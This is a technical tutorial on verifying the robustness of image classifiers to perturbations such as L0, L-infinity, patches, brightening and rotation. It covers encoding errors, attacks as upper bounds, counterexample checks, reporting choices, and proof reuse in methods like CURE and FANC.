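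Researchers also move parts of a specification into the network when the file format cannot express them. For example, VNN-LIB 1.0 did not support linear constraints between variables, so it could not be used to specify that a pixel's value lies between two linear functions of the angle. Ladner and colleagues report that version 2.0, released in 2026, adds nonlinear operations and specifications involving several networks.

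### Common errors in the encoding

If the encoded set contains images that the specification excludes, the verifier may fail to verify a specification that holds, but its proofs remain valid. If the encoded set omits images that the specification includes, the verifier may prove robustness that the classifier does not have.

Normalisation can cause the second kind of error. Suppose a network takes standardised inputs z = (x − 0.5)/0.25, so black is −2 and white is 2. Someone encodes brightening with δ = 0.2 but forgets to convert the threshold of 0.8 and the upper limit of 1. A pixel with x = 0.9 has z = 1.6, which is above the unconverted threshold, so its interval runs from 1.6 to 1 instead of from 1.6 to 2. This makes the input box empty, so it contains no counterexample and a verifier can report "verified" for any network.

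Radii also need converting when the pixel scale changes. The competition's traffic-sign benchmark uses L-infinity radii from 1 to 15, which make sense only for pixel values between 0 and 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 15 becomes about 0.059.

Ignoring the pixel limits of 0 and 1 when encoding a box is harmless because it only adds impossible images. The same error is serious for a uniform brightness shift, where the unclipped images replace the real ones and a proof based on them could be wrong.

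Colour values are easily mistaken for pixels. The description of vggnet16 mentions perturbations of all 150,528 pixels, but 150,528 is the number of colour values. In an L0 specification, the same mistake would let the attacker make only a third of the intended changes.

For geometric transformations, the centre matters as well as the interpolation method and the fill value. The rotation formula in Cohen and colleagues' paper subtracts n/2 from each pixel's index, with indices running from 1 to n. In an image 28 pixels wide, n/2 is 14, but the middle is at 14.5. This half-pixel offset in both directions moves the image by an extra 0.37 pixels at 30°. Their code may use another convention, but anyone comparing two tools should check that both rotate the image about the same point.

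A quick test catches many of these errors. The user creates perturbed images with separate code, ideally the image library of the deployed system, and checks that each image lies in the encoded set. If the encoding adds a layer, the combined network's scores should also match the original network's scores on each perturbed image. With the perturbation size set to zero, they should match the original network's scores on the unperturbed image.

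### Attacks as an upper bound

With any sound verifier, certified accuracy is at most the share of test images that the network classifies correctly both before and after an attack.

For L0, a strong attack is σ-zero, which Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025), in *σ-zero*, designed to change as few input values as possible. The number of changed values jumps from one whole number to the next, so gradient descent cannot reduce it directly. Cinà and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation,

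Σ_i d_i² / (d_i² + σ),

where d_i is the change to value i and σ = 0.001. A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 counts as only 0.09.

At each step, the attack adjusts the image to reduce the correct label's lead and the approximate count of changed values. It then cancels every change smaller than a threshold, which starts at 0.3. If the network misclassifies the image, the threshold rises and more changes are cancelled. Otherwise, the threshold falls. After 1,000 steps, the attack returns the misclassified image with the fewest changed values.

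A stronger attack can give a much tighter upper bound on certified accuracy. On one adversarially trained MNIST network, σ-zero succeeded on 98.0% of images by changing at most 24 pixels, so certified accuracy at t = 24 cannot exceed 2.0%. The next best attack at that limit succeeded on 56.5%, which gives an upper bound of 43.5%.

On colour images, σ-zero counts each colour value separately, so changing all three values of one pixel counts as three changes. Its counterexamples are still valid for a specification that counts pixels, but the upper bound is looser than it could be.

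Geometric perturbations have so few parameters that a grid search is a reasonable attack. Trying every angle from −30° to 30° in steps of 0.1° takes 601 runs of the network, and trying shifts of up to two pixels in each direction in steps of 0.1 pixels takes 1,681. On the toy stroke, right shifts in steps of 0.1 pixels first fail at 0.9, where the margin is −0.17. The proof from the previous sections covers right shifts up to 0.82 pixels, so only the range between 0.82 and 0.9 remains undecided.

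For patches, a search can start by trying a black patch and a white patch at every position. A gradient attack can then adjust the pixel values at the positions with the lowest margins. For brightening, a search can start by turning every free pixel white, but the resulting image may not have the lowest margin. On the stroke with δ = 0.95, the all-white image has a margin of 0.5, while the lowest margin in the set is 0.1.

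### Rerunning counterexamples

A verifier may also return an incorrect counterexample. The verifier's version of the network may round differently from the deployed one, or the image may lie slightly outside the permitted set. The user should therefore check the image against the original specification and run it through the deployed network.

VNN-COMP tightened its check of counterexamples in 2026. Earlier competitions accepted images that violated the input constraints by a small tolerance. As Ladner and colleagues point out, this meant one tool could prove a specification while another returned an image just outside the set, and both could count as correct. Now the image must satisfy the constraints exactly, and the organisers run it through the network with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. If the scores miss the required condition by no more than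 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result cannot count against a tool that reported "verified".

These checks catch errors in practice. The organisers counted 955 results from Agate, a new tool, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, along with 94 from NeuralSAT and 58 from nnenum. Agate's developer attributes some of its 955 to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

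For geometric perturbations such as rotation, the check has to rotate the original image by a specific angle and run the network on the result. Running the network on the returned image is not enough, because that image may not be a true rotation of the original.

A valid counterexample may not be a real mistake by the network. Afzal and colleagues examined L-infinity counterexamples from α,β-CROWN in which the altered digit resembled the network's new label, such as a 0 that had come to look like a 6. For one MNIST network with ε = 0.03, they inspected 695 counterexamples by eye. Their counts imply that the new label was defensible for 79 of them, or 11.4%. (The paper gives 12.86%, but its figure of 88.63% for genuine errors agrees with 11.4%.) Large patches could cause the same problem, since a white bar across a digit can turn it into a different digit.

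### Testing the verifier itself

A wrong "verified" result is harder to detect because it comes with no counterexample image to run through the network. Two VNN-COMP benchmarks test for such errors. SoundnessBench includes specifications with planted counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find, so a tool that reports "verified" for one of these is unsound. SAT ReLU turns 100 logic formulas into small networks. Half of the formulas have a solution and half don't, so the right answer is always known.

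Ordinary robustness benchmarks are less suitable for this purpose. The competition's vision transformer benchmark may not reveal unsound tools, its creators warn, because they removed nearly every instance with a known counterexample. Such instances were deliberately kept in the CIFAR-100 benchmark, where they make up about 18% of the total.

Neither soundness benchmark tests patches, L0 balls or rotations, so they would not catch an error in code written for these perturbations, such as the wrong input range in auto_LiRPA's L0 bound. A user can test such code by running the verifier on images for which an attack has already found a counterexample. If the verifier reports any of them as "verified", either the verifier or the encoding is wrong.

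Rounding errors are harder to test for. PyRAT's developers now claim floating-point soundness only for computations on a CPU, not for faster runs on a GPU. α,β-CROWN can compute in 32-bit or 64-bit precision, and repeating a close case in 64-bit makes a rounding error less likely but does not rule one out.

### How reporting choices change the headline figure

The same experiment can yield several percentages, depending on which images are in the denominator. Deng and colleagues started with 100 images for one of the Fashion-MNIST networks in the FocusBranch experiments, with t = 5. The network classified 86 correctly, 54 of those had no known counterexample, and FocusBranch verified 32.

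| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Verified, among images with no known counterexample | 59% |
| Verified, among correctly classified images | 37% |
| Certified accuracy | 32% |
| Upper bound on certified accuracy | 54% |

The first measure is useful for comparing verifiers, because it leaves out images that no verifier could prove robust. But it depends on the attack. If a better attack broke ten of the 22 undecided images, the figure would rise from 59% to 73% without any change to the verifier.

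The same result can also appear as different percentages when papers use different denominators. Batten and colleagues report 92.9% for MNIST rotations, which is 91 of the 98 correctly classified images. The paper by Cohen and colleagues gives this result as 91%, which is 91 of all 100 images.

The time limit can change which network seems more robust. Ladner and colleagues report on two CIFAR-10 networks that α,β-CROWN tested on 10,000 images, with an L-infinity radius of 2/255 and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

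| Network | Certified | Timed out | Highest possible certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 66.0% | 6.6% | 72.6% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 60.3% | 14.3% | 74.6% |

The standard network leads by almost six points, but the wide one could overtake it if enough of the undecided images are robust.

Average times can mislead when they exclude failures. On one MNIST network with t = 6, CoVerD with the top-t bound averaged 33.1 seconds per verified image, and FocusBranch averaged 53.5 seconds. However, CoVerD verified only 19 images, while FocusBranch verified 49, presumably including harder ones.

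The competition's benchmark of networks with certified training contains 60 instances drawn from the 60,000 tests that include those in the table above. Its creator chose 18 of them (30%) from tests that had timed out, although only 5% of the original tests had. The share of instances that a tool solves is therefore not an estimate of certified accuracy.

Many papers use the first 100 images of the test set. This prevents researchers from picking easy images and lets them compare tools on the same cases. But 100 images give only a rough estimate of the share a verifier can certify across the whole dataset. If it certifies 65 of the 100, and the images are like a random sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 74%. With 10,000 images, the interval would extend about one percentage point either side of the estimate.

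Settings can also depend on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues explain that VNN-COMP participants fix their tools' parameters before the organisers publish the final test sets. Cohen and colleagues instead adjusted Super-DeepG's interval size until it certified about as many test images as FGV, then compared the times. Such tuning cannot make a sound verifier's proofs wrong, but the reported times leave out the extra runs that someone with a new network would need to find a suitable interval size.

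## Why results for one perturbation class may not hold for another

A robustness result for patches may not hold for rotations, either because the network is not robust to rotations or because it is robust to both but the verifier can prove robustness only to patches. The distinction matters because the first problem requires training the network differently, while the second requires only a different verifier.

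### Which sets contain which

A proof for one perturbation set covers every set inside it. An m×m patch changes at most m² pixels, so its perturbation set lies inside the L0 ball of radius m², and a proof for radius 4 covers every 2×2 patch. A proof for every 2×2 patch does not cover the L0 ball of radius 4, because the ball also contains images with four scattered changes.

| A proof for | also covers | but not |
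|---|---|---|
| L0, t pixels | patches of any shape with at most t pixels; brightening, if at most t pixels can rise | larger patches; most shifts and rotations |
| an m×m patch anywhere | any shape that fits inside the square; any single pixel | m² scattered pixels |
| L-infinity, radius ε | brightening with δ up to ε; uniform brightness shifts of up to ε; any transformation that changes no pixel value by more than ε | a pixel repainted by more than ε |
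| brightening, δ | brightening with a smaller δ | any darkening |
| rotation up to φ | smaller rotations | the same rotation with another fill or interpolation |

When one perturbation set lies inside another, a proof for the larger set also covers the smaller one. Gehr and colleagues tested brightening with δ up to 0.085, and all of those sets lie inside the L-infinity ball with ε = 0.1. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* describes a small MNIST network with a certified accuracy of 89.74% at that radius. For the images certified there, the same proofs cover brightening with δ up to 0.085.

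Using an L0 proof to cover patches is rarely worthwhile. The largest radius in the published L0 tests is t = 6, which covers a 2×2 patch but not a 3×3 one. Even for 2×2 patches, the L0 verifier must cover 1.6 × 10¹⁰ choices of four pixels on an MNIST image, whereas a patch verifier needs 729 boxes. Certified defences also do worse on patches when they use an L0 certificate. In Levine and Feizi's comparison on CIFAR-10 with 5×5 patches, certified accuracy was 13.3% with the L0 certificate and 58.1% with the patch certificate.

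An L-infinity proof covers very little rotation. Rotating an image by one degree moves a point 10 pixels from the centre by about 0.17 pixels. If a sharp edge between black and white moves across a pixel there, the pixel's value changes by about 0.17 per degree, so a proof with ε = 0.1 covers at most about 0.6° of rotation.

The names of perturbation classes do not show whether one class contains another. Nakagawa and colleagues used Group-Lasso to verify "patches" that lie on a fixed grid and whose pixels may change only slightly, so a proof for them does not cover a sticker, which can appear anywhere and change pixels by a large amount.

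Counterexamples carry over from patches to L0, the opposite direction to proofs. A 2×2 patch that fools the network is also a counterexample for L0 with t = 4, so the network's accuracy under a quick patch attack is an upper bound on its certified accuracy for L0.

The nine-pixel stroke shows how one classifier fares against different sets:

| Perturbation of the stroke | Worst margin | Specification |
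|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, ε = 0.1 | 2.2 | holds |
| L-infinity, ε = 0.5 | −0.2 | fails |
| Brightening, δ = 0.95 | 0.1 | holds |
| Any 2×2 patch | 0.2 | holds |
| L0, t = 3 | 0.2 | holds |
| L0, t = 4 | −0.25 | fails |
| Right shift of up to 0.82 pixels | 0.094 | holds |
| Right shift of up to one pixel | −0.5 | fails |

The patch specification holds, but the L0 specification with the same number of pixels fails. An attacker can fool the classifier with four pixels only by repainting the whole stroke and one side pixel, and no 2×2 square covers those four. The margins for the patch and for t = 3 are equal by coincidence, since neither perturbation set contains the other.

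Shifting the stroke by a whole pixel changes all nine pixels, some of them by 0.8. To cover this shift, an L0 proof would need t = 9 and an L-infinity proof would need ε = 0.8, but the classifier is robust only up to t = 3 and to ε just under 0.467. An L-infinity proof with ε = 0.46 covers right shifts of up to 0.57 pixels. A direct proof covers shifts of up to 0.82 pixels, so relying on the L-infinity proof would miss almost a third of that range.

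### Training for several classes at once

If neither set of perturbations contains the other, a proof of robustness to one does not establish robustness to the other. The network may still be robust to both, but only a separate test can show whether it is. In earlier tests, robustness carried over in some cases but not others. Chiang and colleagues' networks, trained on square patches, did about as well against other shapes on CIFAR-10 but much worse against straight lines on MNIST. Balunović and colleagues found that adversarial training against small pixel changes did little to protect an MNIST network from translations.

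Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, tried to train one network to be robust to several kinds of pixel change. They used the L-infinity ball, the L2 ball and the L1 ball, which limits the sum of the absolute changes. With the radii they chose, none of these balls contains another.

CURE builds on a training method called SABR. For each training image, SABR uses an attack to find an adversarial image inside the perturbation ball, then computes interval bounds over a small box around that image. Because the box is much smaller than the ball, the bounds are tighter, but the training loss no longer bounds the worst case over the whole ball. This does not affect the soundness of the final certificates, because a separate verifier produces them after training.

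CURE computes this loss for both the L-infinity and the L2 ball. CURE-Joint adds the two losses, CURE-Max uses the larger one, and CURE-Random uses one ball for half of each batch and the other for the rest. CURE-Scratch starts from CURE-Max and penalises differences between the two balls' margin bounds on images that are already certified. It also mixes in the part of an ordinary training step that points in the same direction as the certified training step. CURE-Finetune applies the penalty to a network already trained for L-infinity and takes a fifth as many epochs. None of the variants trains on the L1 ball, so the L1 results measure transfer.

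The last column gives the share of images certified against all three balls:

| Dataset and training | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L-infinity only | 98.7% | 92.1% | 69.6% | 38.9% | 38.5% |
| MNIST, L2 only | 99.4% | 0.0% | 94.5% | 94.7% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, CURE-Scratch | 98.0% | 89.4% | 85.9% | 71.5% | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity only | 51.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
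| CIFAR-10, L2 only | 78.6% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CURE-Scratch | 49.5% | 34.2% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-10, CURE-Finetune | 40.2% | 30.2% | 30.8% | 34.8% | 29.3% |

The radii on MNIST are 0.3 for L-infinity, 1 for L2 and 2 for L1. These radii make the L2 network's failure against L-infinity unsurprising. If all 784 pixels change by the same amount, the L2 norm reaches 1 when each has changed by 1/28, or about 0.036. An L2 proof therefore covers only a small part of an L-infinity ball with ε = 0.3.

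A network trained for two balls can have substantial certified accuracy for all three. On CIFAR-10, CURE-Finetune has the highest certified accuracy against all three, but its clean accuracy is almost 12 points below that of the L-infinity network.

The abstract reports gains of 32.0 percentage points on MNIST (CURE-Scratch), 25.8 on CIFAR-10 (CURE-Finetune) and 10.6 on TinyImageNet (CURE-Random). Because each gain comes from a different variant, someone who picks one variant in advance should expect smaller gains. The MNIST results for CURE-Joint and CURE-Random are identical in every column, which looks like a copying error, since the two networks have different results in the paper's patch test.

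Jiang and colleagues then certified the CIFAR-10 networks against geometric changes, which were not part of training. They used FGV, the interval-based verifier by Yang and colleagues.

| Training | Rotation ±10° | Rotation ±2° with shearing ±2% | Small scaling, rotation, contrast and brightness changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 27.8% | 33.2% | 23.3% |
| L2 only | 36.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
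| CURE-Joint | 35.0% | 41.4% | 28.2% |
| CURE-Scratch | 34.2% | 39.6% | 24.9% |

CURE-Joint gains an average of 6.8 points over the L-infinity network, the figure given in the abstract. (A caption lists CURE-Scratch as having the best average, but it averages 32.9% and CURE-Joint 34.9%.) Training directly for geometric changes is far more effective. Yang and colleagues' network reached 63.2% for rotations of up to 10° with the same verifier, though it also had a much higher clean accuracy. In the other direction, Jiang and colleagues report that a geometrically robust network lacked robustness to the three balls.

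The zeros for the L2 network are suspicious. FGV certified 36.6% of images for every rotation up to 10°, so those images are also robust to rotations of up to 2°. Adding a 2% shear moves each pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by at most about a third of a pixel. Such a small change is unlikely to alter the network's prediction for all of those images. FGV must enclose two parameters at once in the combined test, and if its boxes were wider there, loose bounds alone could produce the zero.

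### What makes a verifier suit one class

Verifiers differ in speed and precision, and how much each matters depends on the perturbation class. The table compares typical specifications for an MNIST image.

| Specification | Subproblems | Inputs that vary in each | Where precision is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightening, δ = 0.085 | 1 box | 84 for one handwritten 8 | only inside the network |
| Any 2×2 patch | 729 boxes | 4 | only inside the network |
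| L0, t = 4 | 292,561 blocks in one CoVerD run | 34 on average | each block frees more pixels than the attacker can change |
| Rotation ±30° in steps of 1° | 60 intervals | 1 angle, but it affects most pixels | in the enclosure of the curve, then inside the network |

A verifier that takes one second per box needs one second for the brightening proof, 12 minutes for the patch proof and more than three days for the L0 proof. An exact but slow verifier can therefore be the best choice for brightening but too slow to be the main verifier for L0, where it can only resolve the few small blocks that a faster verifier leaves unresolved. Most VNN-COMP image benchmarks use one box per image, so a tool's rank there is a poor guide to its value for L0.

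Fast methods can also be too imprecise. Interval bounds suit patches, whose input boxes are exact, but lose much more precision on rotations, where all pixels depend on one angle. On a CIFAR-10 network without geometric training, FGV certified at most 23% for rotation, while Super-DeepG certified 65%.

Splitting the input range is more practical for rotation than for brightening. Rotation has only one range to halve, the angle, so halving it quickly tightens the bounds. With 84 pixels free to brighten, halving each pixel's range just once would give 2⁸⁴ boxes, so the verifier has to split on the ReLUs instead.

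The subproblems for one image overlap more in some perturbation classes than in others, so a verifier that exploits the overlap will gain more on those classes.

### Reusing an L-infinity proof for patches

An L-infinity ball with ε = 0.1 does not contain every image made by repainting a 2×2 patch, but inside the network the bounds computed for the ball often contain those for the patch. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* tests this on an MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons, using 1,000 images with a successful L-infinity proof and two random patch positions on each. The patch's bounds lay entirely within the ball's in 61.4% of cases after the first layer and 82.7% after the fifth. With ε = 0.2, the figures were 62.9% and 86.6%.

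Once the patch's bounds lie inside those of the L-infinity ball, the rest of the ball's proof applies to the patch too. An L-infinity proof can therefore cover a patch, but this must be checked for each network, image and patch position.

The paper offers two explanations. Bounds get looser from layer to layer, so a set that starts with a different shape is more likely to end up inside them. Networks also tend to give similar images increasingly similar internal values, and this tendency may extend to sets of images.

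The method built on this observation first looks for the largest ε at which DeepZ, the zonotope verifier, can prove the L-infinity specification. It takes the resulting set at an inner layer, encloses it in a box, and shrinks the box until DeepZ can prove that every point inside leads to the correct label. The final box is called a template. For each patch position, DeepZ then computes bounds only up to that layer. If the bounds lie inside the template, the proof for that position is complete. Otherwise, DeepZ continues to the output, so sharing proofs loses no precision.

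Templates are boxes because checking whether a box contains a set takes only two comparisons per neuron, while checking whether one zonotope contains another is generally infeasible at this size.

Fischer and his co-authors on the paper measured how many of the 2×2 patch positions match a template on networks with seven layers of 200 neurons, trained with Chiang and colleagues' method:

| Dataset | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Positions DeepZ can verify |
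|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 18.6% | 85.6% | 94.1% | 95.2% | 95.7% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1% | 27.1% | 33.7% | 34.4% | 34.3% | 42.2% |

A template at an early layer saves more work per match but gets fewer matches. Even if every position matched at layer 2 of the MNIST network, the whole procedure would be only 2.51 times faster, because DeepZ still has to process the first two layers for each position. The measured speed-up at layer 2 was 1.83 times.

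With templates at both layer 2 and layer 3, the results were as follows:

| Network | Certified accuracy | DeepZ alone | With shared proofs | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7 layers of 200 | 81% | 2.10 s | 1.10 s | 1.9 |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 500 | 66% | 2.70 s | 1.32 s | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 200 | 29% | 3.28 s | 2.45 s | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers of 500 | 28% | 5.48 s | 4.48 s | 1.2 |

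The certified accuracies are lower than the shares of verified positions because an image is certified only if every position is verified. For 3×3 patches, the speed-ups were about 1.6× on MNIST and 1.3× on CIFAR-10.

### The same method on rotations

For geometric changes, the template comes from an L-infinity ball around a rotated copy of the image. Fischer et al. verified a combination of rotations of up to 2°, contrast changes of up to 10% and brightness changes of up to 1% on 100 MNIST images. They split the rotation range into r parts.

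| r | Images verified | Parts matched | DeepZ alone | With shared proofs | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 73% | 73.1% | 3.06 s | 1.87 s | 1.6 |
| 6 | 91% | 91.0% | 9.29 s | 3.81 s | 2.4 |
| 8 | 93% | 94.2% | 20.64 s | 7.48 s | 2.8 |
| 10 | 95% | 94.9% | 38.50 s | 13.38 s | 2.9 |

Finer splitting helps twice here. It makes each part easier to prove, and it spreads the cost of the template over more parts. (DeepZ's own time rises almost thirteenfold between r = 4 and r = 10, which suggests that the number of boxes grows faster than r. The other two parameters may have been split as well.)

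The gain is smaller over a wide range of angles. For rotations of up to 40°, split into 200 parts, one template matched 38.0% of the parts and reduced the time from 11.79 to 9.15 seconds. Three templates, around three different angles, matched 58.5% and reduced the time to 8.34 seconds. For patches, however, extra templates slowed the method down. On MNIST, four templates raised the match rate from 94.1% to 95.0% but took 3.49 seconds, longer than DeepZ alone.

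One template around the original image can serve every patch position, because the set of perturbed images for each position includes the original. The set of images rotated by 30° to 30.4° does not, and a template around the upright digit may be far from it. In the 40° test, DeepZ verified 82.1% of the parts, but only 15% of images passed as a whole.

How well this works also depends on the network. In a fully connected layer, a change to any pixel can affect every neuron, so the effects of a patch and of an L-infinity perturbation soon spread to the same neurons. In a convolutional network, the effects stay local for several layers. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* therefore predicts that matches will occur later in such networks, when there is less work left to save.

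### FANC and the speed-up of 4.1

FANC, a tool by Ugare and colleagues, reuses proofs between networks. Developers often compress a trained network before deployment, either by quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, or by pruning, which removes the smallest weights. The compressed network is a different function, so it needs its own proof.

FANC creates templates on the original network. It divides the image into squares and, for each square, finds a large L-infinity perturbation of its pixels that DeepZ can still verify. To transfer a template, FANC runs the unperturbed image through the compressed network and widens the template to include a small box around the result. FANC keeps the widened template only if DeepZ proves that it leads to the correct label in the compressed network. The rest works as before, and DeepZ finishes every proof that no template can shorten.

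Ugare and colleagues tested four networks, all trained with Chiang and colleagues' method for patches:

| Network | Layers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 7 linear | 1,400 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 2 convolutional, 4 linear | 2,456 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 7 linear | 1,400 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 4 convolutional, 4 linear | 8,960 |

They quantized each network to 16-bit floating-point numbers, 16-bit integers and 8-bit integers, and verified 25 random images per dataset. The next table gives the range of speed-ups over plain DeepZ across the three formats.

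| Test | Fully connected, MNIST | Convolutional, MNIST | Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightening | 2.80–4.13 | 1.51–2.51 | – | – |
| L0, random triples | 3.03–3.93 | 1.61–1.72 | 1.00–1.75 | 1.19–1.39 |
| L0, central triples | 1.57–2.63 | 1.43–1.53 | 1.14–1.75 | 1.25–1.28 |
| 2×2 patches | 2.24–2.63 | 1.34–1.41 | 1.13–1.64 | 1.28–1.41 |
| Rotation, ±5° | 1.76–2.40 | 1.28–1.43 | – | – |

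The "up to 4.1x" in the abstract is the result for brightening on one small fully connected network in one number format. The best result is 2.40x for rotation and 2.63x for patches, and the median over all the quantization tests is 1.55x.

These figures also exclude the time to create the templates, which was 11.21 seconds for the fully connected MNIST network. With the templates ready, the brightening proofs took 9.22 seconds. If we count template creation and the verification of both the original and one compressed network, the speed-up for that case falls from 4.13 to 2.27. Over all tests, the end-to-end speed-up ranges from 0.99 to 2.35. It improves when several compressed networks share the same templates.

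Much of the difference between classes comes from how often the templates match. On the convolutional MNIST network, 97% to 98% of the brightening boxes fell inside a template, compared with 68% to 71% of the patches and 41% to 54% of the rotations. For L-infinity balls, FANC gives no overall speed-up. Each image has only one box to prove, so creating even one template takes at least as long as the proof it would replace.

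Ugare and colleagues tested pruning only with patch perturbations. On the fully connected MNIST network, the speed-up stayed near 2.8x with up to 60% of the weights removed, then dropped to 1.09x at 70%. It is unknown whether the speed-up would persist to the same level of pruning for the other perturbation classes.

### What the L0 tests in FANC fix

The two L0 tests do not verify an L0 ball. In each subproblem, three chosen pixels may take any value and all others stay fixed. The "random" test uses 1,000 random triples of pixels. An MNIST image has about 80 million triples, so the test covers roughly one in 80,000. (The paper counts them as triples of 729 pixels, but 729 is the number of positions of a 2×2 patch. The image has 784 pixels.)

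The "central" test uses all 1,140 triples of pixels from a 5×4 block in the middle of the image. If DeepZ verifies every triple, the network is robust to changes to any three pixels in that block, but an attack that changes even one pixel outside it may still succeed.

Ugare and colleagues explain that they did not check every triple because doing so was impractical. Their tests are a reasonable way to time a tool on many small boxes, but they do not show how long a proof for the whole ball would take. "Verified" in these tests also means much less than L0 robustness with t = 3. Calzone proved the full statement a year later by using larger blocks instead of triples.

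The paper also gives no δ for brightening, so readers cannot tell how large the boxes were. It omits rotation on CIFAR-10 on the grounds that robust networks were not obtainable, although DeepG had already certified 65% of images for rotations of up to 10°. It reports times rather than certified accuracies, so its results do not show how the networks' robustness differs between perturbation classes.

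### Checking a published claim

The abstract by Jiang and colleagues claims that CURE also improves robustness to patches that played no part in training, by 16.0 points on CIFAR-10. Here are the certified accuracies for 2×2 patches behind it, with Chiang and colleagues' small patch-trained networks for comparison:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Patches | 39.9% | 91.5% |
| CURE-Random | 16.0% | 72.8% |
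| CURE-Scratch | 10.1% | 77.4% |
| CURE-Joint | 0.2% | 68.5% |
| CURE-Max | 0.1% | 65.8% |
| L-infinity only | 0.0% | 68.9% |
| L2 only | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A robustness proof for one set of perturbations covers another set only if the first contains the second. Changing four black pixels to white in an MNIST image gives an L2 norm of 2 and an L1 norm of 4, twice the radii of the L2 and L1 balls in the MNIST tests, and the gap is wider on CIFAR-10. The proofs for the three balls therefore do not establish robustness to patches. Jiang and colleagues instead ran Chiang and colleagues' interval verifier for every patch position, so the 16.0% is a certified accuracy.

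The improvement evidently depends on the CURE variant, not just on training for two balls. Two of the four variants gained almost nothing on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST the same two did slightly worse than training for L-infinity alone.

Comparisons between networks also depend on whether the verifier's bounds are equally tight for each. Interval bounds are tight only on networks that training has adapted to them, and they can be very misleading on others, such as the L2 network on MNIST. That network has a certified accuracy of 94.7% for the L1 ball of radius 2. The ball contains every image with two repainted pixels, so the network is robust to any two changed pixels on at least 94.7% of images. When four adjacent pixels can change, the interval verifier certifies no images. The network's actual robustness is very unlikely to drop that far, so this result must be mostly due to the verifier's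 loose bounds.

The L-infinity network's zero on CIFAR-10, which is the baseline for the 16.0-point difference, may have the same cause. If so, CURE-Random has made the network easier to certify, which is useful, but not necessarily harder to fool. Running CROWN on each of the 961 patch positions, and a patch attack on the same images, would show how much of the difference comes from the networks themselves.

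Someone who needs robustness to patches can instead train for patches directly. With the same kind of verifier, this gave 39.9% on CIFAR-10 with small networks and 51.9% with a larger network.
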